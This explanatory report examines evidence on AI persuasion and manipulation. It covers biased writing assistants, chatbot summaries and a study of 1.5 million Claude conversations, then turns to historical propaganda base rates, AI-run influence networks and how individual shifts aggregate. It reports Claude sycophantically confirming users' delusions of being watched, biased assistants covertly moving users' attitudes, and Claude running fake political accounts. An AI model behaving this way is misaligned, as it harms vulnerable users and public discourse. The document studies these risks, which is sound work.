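An earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), even found a benefit. People talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week, and on four of the seven days they felt less lonely afterwards than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers feels caring. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it excluded anyone who quit because they disliked the chatbot.

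These trials measure attachment and wellbeing, and none of the results above shows whether an attached user becomes easier to persuade about politics or money. The closest evidence comes from a much simpler task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a slightly biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Over 300 rounds, their own judgements became more biased. People can therefore absorb a bias through repetition without hearing any argument for it. But hardly anyone has a prior opinion about a set of faces, and the researchers had told participants that the AI was trained for the task.

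Trust in chatbots can also fall. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are less persuaded by models they see as politically biased. Most people in its control group did not yet have strong views about such bias, but politicians and business leaders increasingly accuse chatbots of it. If the public comes to believe them, experiments from the past few years could overstate how persuasive chatbots will be in political arguments, even as people rely on them more for personal advice.

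### Suggestions, summaries and defaults

Most tests of manipulation use a chatbot that argues for a position. AI can also influence people when it finishes their sentences or summarises what they don't have time to read.

Research on writing assistants starts from the experiment described earlier on writing about social media. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, people who wrote without a slanted assistant had balanced opinions, and 33% of them said that social media is not good for society. Among people whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said that it is good for society.

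A successor, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended the design to more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

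That is about the same as the effect of the single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, and roughly ten times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks. The subjects and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the idea that the passing remarks failed because they interrupted people who were thinking about something else. A writing assistant, by contrast, makes its suggestions just as the user is deciding what to say about the subject.

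Scientific American notes that attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the AI's suggested text. The suggestions had more influence than similar arguments shown as ordinary text, most people did not notice the bias, and warnings made no difference. A possible explanation comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), which found that people who write with an AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating and building on the AI's. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent time thinking about the AI's point instead of their own.

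These experiments were also short, but they detected the effect. A company's safety test would miss it, however long the test ran, if it covered only conversations in which the chatbot tries to persuade. The results are limited because the researchers gave the assistants a deliberate bias, stronger than most commercial products are likely to have, and surveyed people immediately after they finished writing.

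Evidence on unintended bias is weaker. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers then asked their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

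| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summary moved readers by a tenth of a point. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. The ordinary summary had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. Because Wikipedia is not a neutral standard, the result shows that the two sources differ, but not which of them is slanted. Still, every fact in the summaries was accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade, so a scan for falsehoods or manipulative wording would again find nothing.

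Chatbot summaries may affect purchases more than political opinions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. This figure is a poor guide to effects on political opinions because shoppers usually know little about a product beforehand and hear no opposing arguments.

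AI can also affect people who never use it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help with writing changes how others see the writer and the writer's views. If an assistant makes a hesitant letter to a politician sound certain, the politician may misjudge what voters think. Surveys of users before and after they use the assistant can't detect this, because no voter has changed their mind.

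### Harm to one user in 10,000

An average can hide severe harm if very few people suffer it. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on 9,999 of every 10,000 users, but raises the other user's confidence that the neighbours are spying on them by 80 points on a 0 to 100 scale, from doubt to near certainty. The average shift is 0.008 points, which no experiment described so far could distinguish from zero. Among 100 million users, 10,000 would come to believe their neighbours are spying on them.

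Most experiments would not include anyone this vulnerable. If participants were a random sample of users, the OpenAI and MIT trial would have had a 9% chance of including one such person, and the four-week British trial an 18% chance. The nine Google DeepMind studies, with 10,101 participants, would together have had a 64% chance. The real chances are probably lower, since people in a severe crisis are less likely to sign up for research and keep to its schedule.

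Finding one case would not be enough, because some people develop such beliefs without a chatbot. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do so anyway and the chatbot doubles the risk. Researchers would then need about 235,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to let the harm happen, whereas in a responsible trial they would monitor participants and intervene. Drug trials have the same problem with rare side effects, which are often discovered only after a drug is on sale. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to monitoring drugs after release is looking for signs of harm in real conversations.

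### Signs of harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs about reality, making moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values.

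To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and the researchers studied summaries of similar cases. They distinguished the potential for harm, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion, from signs that harm had occurred, such as the user acting on the delusion or expressing regret.

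The table's last column applies the rates to a service with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Cases per day in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
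| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

In some conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that they were right about being stalked or watched, or that they were prophets. Some users who adopted distorted beliefs ended relationships, confronted people they suspected, or lost money, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once.

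These beliefs usually began with an idea the user suggested. Claude agreed, and the user built on its agreement. Claude rarely invented the beliefs outright or talked anyone into them. In a typical persuasion experiment, by contrast, the chatbot argues against the participant's view, so a model could be bad at persuasion and still cause this kind of harm. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

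User ratings are a poor way to detect harm. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than the rest, as did those in which the user had adopted a distorted belief. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. However, when tested, a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged harmful ones.

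The rate of potentially harmful conversations rose during 2025 in this second set, especially after May. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, since many people who regret something never return to tell the chatbot. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Even a very accurate classifier can greatly overstate how often rare events occur. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%, roughly the reported rate of distorted beliefs.

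The figures also count conversations rather than people. If the cases were spread randomly, someone with ten conversations a week would have a 22% chance of at least one distorted belief within a year. More likely, a small number of people account for many of the cases, which would mean that far fewer users are affected, but each more seriously. The researchers could not check this because they examined each conversation separately.

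The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Some of these users would have believed they were being followed even if they had never opened a chatbot, and might have found agreement on an internet forum or from a friend. A chatbot may have talked other users out of a delusion, but a search for harm would not record those cases. The logs are good evidence that a widely used assistant sometimes reinforces dangerous beliefs, but they can't show how many more people hold such beliefs because of it.

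### Pressure on a few decision-makers

A short experiment that measures the average change in participants' opinions could miss the manipulation of one particular person, such as an official who can approve a weapons sale or an engineer who can switch off a security system. The manipulator can pick the target who seems most likely to give in, learn about that person, and keep trying for months. The target might also make the decision the manipulator wants out of fear or loyalty, without changing any opinion.

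The danger also depends on how many people have to agree. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of giving way, as in the earlier example, an attacker who needs only one of them has a 64% chance of success. If three have to approve the harmful decision, the chance falls to about 8%. The targets are equally easy to persuade in both cases, so a measure of persuasion alone can't distinguish the two cases.

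However, independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 relied on the same biased assistant and always gave way together or not at all, the chance would be 5% whether the rule required one approval or three.

Decision-makers may already be exposed to such influence. Sharma and colleagues mention that UK MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites research in which experts accepted a model's suggestions with little revision. An official could also be influenced without ever using a chatbot, if an aide summarises a long report with AI and the summary leaves out the main objection. These examples don't show that AI has changed an important decision, but they do mean that an attacker would not always need to start a conversation.

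There are good reasons to doubt that such attacks would often work. Powerful people are used to being lobbied, and most have colleagues who can object. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room did, but far less often when just one other person disagreed with the group. Discussing a decision with a sceptical adviser gives an official similar protection, unless the official keeps the conversation with the AI secret.

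Researchers can hardly test directly how often an AI could manipulate someone in an important position. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes. Few important positions have 300 holders, and the holders talk to one another, so the attempts would not be independent. A realistic test would also mean secretly pressing a real official to do something dangerous. Asking for consent first would put the official on guard, and an official pressed to do something harmless instead would have little reason to resist.

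Volunteers can play officials, but they lack the experience and advisers that might protect a real official, and the pressures that might make one give in. An experiment with volunteers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. Employers already test real targets in a limited way by sending staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. This works because the click is harmless and takes a second, whereas the attacks that matter most might involve weeks of conversation and a decision that would be unsafe to let the target carry out.

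## What does the record of mass persuasion show?

Nobody can ethically test whether an AI could swing an election or incite a massacre, but people have attempted both with older technology, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these attempts. A threat model can use those measurements as base rates, then adjust the estimate for AI up or down for a stated reason, such as an AI's ability to answer objections.

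Election adverts and canvassers have usually changed very few people's choice of candidate, but some television channels and radio stations have changed the behaviour of a substantial share of their audience.

### The persuasion rate

Comparing a postcard with a television channel requires a common measure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and were not already convinced. A 1998 experiment in New Haven, in which canvassers encouraged people to vote, shows how to calculate it:

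- Turnout was 47.2% among the people the canvassers set out to visit and 44.8% in a control group, a difference of 2.4 percentage points.
- The canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people on their list. Dividing 2.4 by 0.279 gives an effect of 8.6 points among those they reached.
- In the control group, 55.2% did not vote. Dividing 8.6 by 0.552 gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%.

In other words, the visit persuaded about one in six of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home. A threat model needs the reverse calculation, from the persuasion rate to the change in the result. If a persuader reaches 5% of voters, half of whom already agree, and persuades 10% of the rest, the result changes by only a quarter of a percentage point.

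The measure can err in either direction. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the true rate. When researchers don't know how many people read a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone did, which makes the rate too low, so their figure of 1.0% for postcards in the New Haven experiment is a lower bound.

By this measure, chatbots do not look unusually persuasive. With the one-sided cards in the Google DeepMind policy studies as the baseline, the chatbot with a covert goal had a persuasion rate of about 8% for signing a petition. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report rates of 4.5% and 20.5% for two sets of phone calls encouraging people to vote, and almost 30% for door-to-door fundraising.

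### Campaign contact and advertising

Those high rates are for getting people to vote or give money. Changing whom they vote for is much harder. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts in US campaigns, and added nine new studies. In general elections, contact during the last two months raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55. At that rate, a campaign would win over about one in 800 people it contacts. The nine new studies, all of door-to-door canvassing, found an average effect of zero.

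Contact earlier in a campaign sometimes worked briefly. In one experiment, television adverts raised support by 5.4 points in an immediate survey, but the effect had vanished by a later one. Kalla and Broockman suggest that voters return to their party as election day approaches and they hear from both sides.

Persuasion was easier when voters had no party label to rely on. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points (margin of error 1.4 to 5.0). The paper also reports "clear significant effects" in primary elections, but the margin of error there runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points, so the evidence is weaker. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots also moved opinions much further on a ballot measure than on presidential candidates.

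These figures give a starting point for estimating the effect of AI canvassing. In the laboratory, AI models moved opinions about twice as far as professional canvassers did. If that ratio held close to a general election, an AI would win over one person in 400 instead of one in 800. Better targeting is one reason to raise that estimate. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman report that a canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find persuadable voters. In one state, targeting based on the results gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have. Software that holds thousands of conversations a day could run such experiments much more cheaply.

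An average near zero could also hide adverts that work very well on some people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 presidential campaign. In 59 experiments, 34,000 people watched real campaign adverts or, in the control group, an advert for car insurance. The 49 campaign adverts moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, as much as eight weeks of covert remarks moved opinions on universal basic income. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

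The effects varied little between attack and promotional adverts, between parties, or between swing states and the rest of the country. That counts against the idea that a campaign only has to match the right advert to the right voter. The participants had agreed to watch, which many television viewers would not. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested adverts outside a survey in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice*. They randomly chose areas of Florida to receive Facebook and Instagram adverts before the 2018 midterms. People saw the adverts more than 1.1 million times, but the adverts had very little effect on the Democratic vote share.

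### Social media in 2016 and 2020

During the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 32 million Americans could have seen its posts on Twitter. They also surveyed 1,496 Twitter users, examined what had appeared in their feeds, and found that 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to support Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

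Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in people's opinions or votes. They estimated that the vote shifted 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. The upper end is about the size of Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, but it applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, it would be less than 0.2 points.

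Because exposure was not random, the study can't prove that the posts had no effect. It also doesn't cover Facebook, the hacking of political opponents, or any loss of trust in elections caused by news of the interference. A foreign government that wants to damage confidence in an election may benefit from being caught.

Researchers had more control in 2020, when Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political adverts from some of their feeds for the six weeks before the presidential election. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political adverts a week. Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or votes.

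The paper gives the largest effects compatible with its data as 0.0069 "percentage points" for turnout and 0.027 for votes. About 27,000 people answered the final Facebook survey, too few for estimates that precise, so these figures must be proportions. The true limits are therefore about 0.7 points for turnout and 2.7 points for the gap between the candidates, which doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close election. The results are also a poor test of persuasion across party lines, because most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters. Nearly half were requests for donations, and only about a quarter were meant to persuade.

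Two related experiments changed more than the adverts people saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of their attitudes. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues had people deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Political participation fell, mainly online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump, but the evidence fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Six weeks without a platform can't undo what someone absorbed from it over the previous ten years, so these experiments provide little evidence about slow effects.

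A campaign could sensibly buy adverts whose effect is too small for a large experiment to detect, as estimates in a research brief from the Cato Institute show. The brief estimates that online adverts in 2020 yielded at most 30 net votes per $1,000, compared with 6 for television adverts in earlier research. The online figure is an upper limit and the television figure is an average, so the comparison doesn't show that online adverts work better.

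Small effects can also spread. In 2010, Facebook showed 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote in the US congressional elections. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or one for every 1,000 who received it. Another 280,000 people voted because of its influence on their friends, so an experiment that looked only at the recipients would have missed four-fifths of the effect. The indirect influence was confined to close friends, who probably also knew each other offline. Most people also already approve of voting, and a divisive opinion might not spread as easily.

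### Partisan television

Larger changes have come from media that people followed for months or years. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, studied the arrival of Fox News, a conservative cable channel launched in October 1996. By 2000, it was available in about 20% of US towns with cable. Availability depended largely on which company ran the local cable network and when it signed a contract, so some towns had the channel while otherwise similar towns did not.

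Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox News was available than in towns where it was not. The towns with Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained the party about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Some of the extra Republican votes came from people who would not otherwise have voted.

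The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. Counting anyone who remembered watching in the past week, Fox News persuaded between 3% and 8% of its non-Republican viewers. Counting only people whose viewing diaries recorded at least half an hour in a week, the rate was between 11% and 28%. The number of votes changed is the same in both cases. The same problem will arise with chatbots, because a study could count everyone who has the app or only those who discuss politics with it.

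Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the effect's approximate size with different data and found that it grew between 2000 and 2008, as the channel's audience expanded and its coverage became more conservative. This is a reason to be cautious about short trials of AI assistants, because a company can change a product's slant after people have come to rely on it.

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the main television channels supported the government's party, except for the independent channel NTV. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite research that found opposition parties won 19.0% of the vote in areas where people could watch NTV and 16.8% elsewhere, which implies a persuasion rate of about 10%. The effect was largest among people who knew little about politics and used few other sources.

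### Radio in Nazi Germany and Rwanda

The best-known fears about propaganda come from radio, which researchers have also studied by comparing places with good and bad reception. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues found that while the democratic government controlled the news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio access. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, and by the election in March, five weeks later, the effect had reversed.

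Once the Nazis were in power, radio led more people in some places to denounce Jews to the authorities and commit antisemitic acts. It was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong, and it backfired where antisemitism had been weak. Even with a state monopoly on broadcasting, the regime could not change everyone's beliefs in the same direction.

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM encouraged Hutus to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared these villages in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) and attributed about 10% of the participation in the violence, or roughly 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. For militia violence, the indirect effect on neighbouring villages was larger than the direct effect on villages that could receive the broadcasts.

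The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, saw a smaller role for the station. He argued in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) that most people joined in because others recruited them face to face, and that radio mainly reinforced this. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a broadcast could mobilise a few local organisers who then recruited their neighbours. Listeners may also have taken the broadcasts as a sign that the authorities would not punish them for killing. In that case, the station changed behaviour without changing what people thought of Tutsis, and a survey of attitudes would have missed much of its effect.

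### What the large cases share

| Case | Length of exposure | Rival sources | State backing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2000 | Up to four years | Many | No | 0.4 to 0.7 points of the vote |
| NTV, 1999 | Months | Pro-government channels | No, it opposed the government | About 2 points of the vote |
| German radio, 1933 | Five weeks before the election, then years | Few on air | Yes | Reversed radio's earlier anti-Nazi effect |
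| RTLM, 1994 | Months | Few | Close ties to the regime | About 10% of participation in the violence |

In all four cases, people could return to the same source for weeks or longer. Persuasion affected votes even without state backing, but the two cases that led to violence had it, and in both the state also controlled the police and the courts. Competition seems to weaken the effect. Fox News still had an effect in towns with more cable channels, but a smaller one. In several cases, part of the effect came from people who were already sympathetic and only needed prompting to act.

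Four cases can't show how often such conditions produce a large effect, since researchers tend to study media that seem to have mattered. East Germany is one counterexample, because years of exposure to a rival view of the world did not turn viewers against their government. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with the communist regime than those who could not, apparently because the programs entertained them.

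A popular AI assistant offers the repeated exposure that the large cases have in common and that adverts and canvassers lack. But in most countries, people can check its answers against other chatbots, the news and their friends, just as Fox News viewers could change the channel. The closest parallel to 1933 would be a government that controls the only assistant people are allowed to use, and little of the experimental evidence on chatbots comes from such a setting.

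### Why effects shrink at scale

Even successful interventions often have smaller effects when organisations adopt them widely. The best evidence concerns nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded letter about an unpaid bill. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", which test them for governments.

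Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. This sixfold difference doesn't by itself show that laboratory and academic results generally shrink that much in the real world, or that the same discount applies to AI persuasion.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to publication bias. Journals prefer striking results, and a small study usually finds one only if it overestimates the effect by chance. Removing this share of the gap lowers the academic average to about 3.6 points, leaving a difference of about two and a half times. Most of that remaining difference came from features of the nudges, such as their subject and method.

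The major experiments on AI persuasion are less open to publication bias. They have thousands of participants, and researchers have published null results, such as the near-zero effect of covert persuasion over eight weeks. A discount for this bias makes more sense for small studies, such as the one with 233 participants that reported large effects of a manipulative assistant. For the large experiments, there are still reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary use, including the low attention and brief exposure already described. An estimate should account for each of these separately to avoid discounting the same weakness twice.

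### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators rarely know whether an online influence operation changed anyone's mind, so they often measure how far its content spread. Ben Nimmo proposed a six-category system for this in *The Breakout Scale* (2020).

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
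| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

The scale helps investigators decide which operations need an urgent response, and it discourages panic over fake accounts that nobody reads. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject went beyond Category 2.

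However, a post can spread without changing beliefs. It can reach millions of people because they mock it or already agree with it. An operation can also reach Category 6 by calling for violence, even if nobody acts. The scale suits public posts that people pass on, so it would miss an assistant that influenced a million users one at a time by slanting its private answers.

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, illustrates the difference. It posed as an American newspaper and filled its pages with articles that AI had rewritten from other outlets. In 2023, it helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. The BBC's *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid* (2023) reports that members of the US Congress repeated the claim, which would put it in Category 5. Congress still approved a large new aid package in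 April 2024. The story may have strengthened some opponents' resolve, but its spread alone does not show whether it changed any votes.

AI mainly made that website more productive. Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A propagandist can therefore use AI to save labour without making the articles less persuasive, but the extra articles matter only if people read them.

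Anthropic described a more ambitious use in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The operator seems to have wanted lasting relationships more than attention. That approach would score low on the breakout scale even if it worked.

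A developer can monitor only the models that run on its own systems, so its reports can leave out operators who download an open model and run it themselves. Small open models can be made about as persuasive as older commercial ones, so the operations in these reports may not be typical.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns are easier to observe, and a growing number used AI to text voters before the US midterms in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns load the systems with approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some want to learn what voters care about, and others also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used the technology even though he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI".

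Political texting appears to have limited reach, by the industry's own figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026), a partner at the texting company Vector Political says the company had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages. The partner also puts the response rate at 5% to 10%, which would mean at least 125,000 replies if each message went to a different person. The figures are compatible if most people who reply don't go on to have a conversation, or if the company texted the same people several times.

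The company would have gained 1,500 votes across all its clients' races if all 30,000 conversations were attempts to persuade, half of those voters did not already support the candidate, and the persuasion rate was 10%, similar to that of Fox News or NTV. That many votes could decide a very close local election, but the estimate is generous because ordinary campaign contact has an average effect close to zero in general elections. No published experiment has measured how many votes these conversations changed, and the companies told NPR that their clients are reluctant to discuss them in public.

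The bots' reach could grow quickly. Convos, another texting company, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026; by July it had about half that number. Disclosure laws may reduce the effect, since campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. The conversations can also help a campaign even if they persuade nobody. NPR reports that campaigns shape their later messages using the information the bots collect about what voters want.

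## How do individual changes add up across a society?

The estimate of 1,500 extra votes for a texting company's clients came from multiplying an average effect by a number of people. The same calculation can be done with laboratory results. If a chatbot wins over one in 100 users, and ten million people use it, it should win over 100,000. That is right only if nobody else is trying to persuade the same people, if those 100,000 have no influence on anyone else, and if each extra convert matters as much as the last. Where these assumptions fail, the effect on a society can be much smaller or larger than calculated.

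### Opposing campaigns and shared slants

Suppose one campaign's chatbot moves three of every 100 voters from candidate A to candidate B, and a rival's chatbot moves a different three from B to A. Together they change 6% of votes, but the result is the same as if neither existed. If the rival reaches only half as many people, it moves 1.5 voters per 100 to A, and the first campaign keeps half of its gain.

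Even when two opposing chatbots have no net effect on average opinion, voters may still have picked up false beliefs from both. The two sides can also move apart while the average stays the same. If supporters of a policy start at 60 on a 0 to 100 scale and opponents at 40, and each group talks to a chatbot that moves it 5 points further in its own direction, the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

How much individual changes cancel out also depends on how many different systems people use. Suppose 100 assistants have equal numbers of users, and each assistant has its own random slant that typically moves its users 2 points to the left or right. Most of these shifts cancel across the population, leaving a typical net shift of 0.2 points (2 divided by the square root of 100). With five assistants the net shift is typically about 0.9 points, and with one it is the full 2 points. The typical effect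 on each user is the same in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish the cases by experimenting on individual users.

This is correlated influence, and having many competing products doesn't rule it out. If 100 assistants learned from similar text and all share a slant of 1 point, the slant stays at 1 point however many assistants there are. It also doesn't have to come from anything that looks like persuasion. Professor Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, senior author of a study on how AI could steer collective opinion, describes AI-mediated communication as a subtle form of influence that the law has yet to catch up with (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

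### Close results

Persuading more people doesn't always change the outcome. In a race between two candidates, a gain of one percentage point is enough for a candidate who would have won 49.6% of the vote to win, but a candidate who would have won 45% still loses. Each voter who switches is lost to one side and gained by the other, so a one-point shift changes the gap between the candidates by two points. It therefore changes the result only if the gap was less than two points and the shift favours the candidate who was behind.

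In a parliament with many seats, the effect is more gradual. Suppose a party's support ranges evenly from 30% to 70% across 200 districts. A one-point gain in every district wins it about five more seats, in the districts where it would otherwise have had between 49% and 50%. That might give it a majority or make no difference.

A threat model therefore needs to estimate both the persuasive effect and the likelihood of a close result. An attacker can improve the odds by choosing close races, so the average race is a poor guide to the risk from a deliberate campaign. Other kinds of harm have thresholds too. A bank with enough cash to repay 10% of its deposits can cover withdrawals of 9% but is in trouble at 11%, and news of the trouble can lead other customers to withdraw their money.

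### When people pass a belief on

In the simplest model of spread, each person who changes their mind changes the minds of *r* others on average. If a chatbot persuades 1,000 people and *r* is 0.2, those people persuade 200 others, who persuade 40, who persuade 8, and so on, for a total of 1,250. In general, the total for each person the chatbot persuades is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1.

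| *r* | Multiplier | Total if a chatbot persuades 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 |

A rough estimate of *r* is good enough when *r* is low, because an error of 0.1 hardly changes the total, but when *r* is near 1 the same error can double it. If *r* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because each round is at least as large as the one before and the belief keeps spreading until there is no one left who might accept it.

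None of the chatbot experiments described so far measures *r*. The Facebook message that encouraged people to vote in 2010 gives a hint of how large it can be. The message's total effect, including its effect on friends, was 5.7 times its direct effect, which in the simple model would require an *r* of about 0.82. But many of those friends also saw the message, and may have responded to it rather than to a change in someone's behaviour. For conspiracy theories, the finding that persuaded participants barely changed their mock posts suggests a much lower value.

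The model also leaves out friends who talk a new convert out of the belief. Suppose *r* is 0.5 among people who keep their new belief, but friends change the minds of 40% of converts before they influence anyone. Of the original 1,000, only 600 remain convinced. They persuade 300 others, of whom 180 remain convinced. If this pattern continues, the lasting total is about 860, compared with 2,000 if nobody had changed back. Social contact can therefore reduce the effect of persuasion as well as multiply it.

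### Beliefs that need several sources

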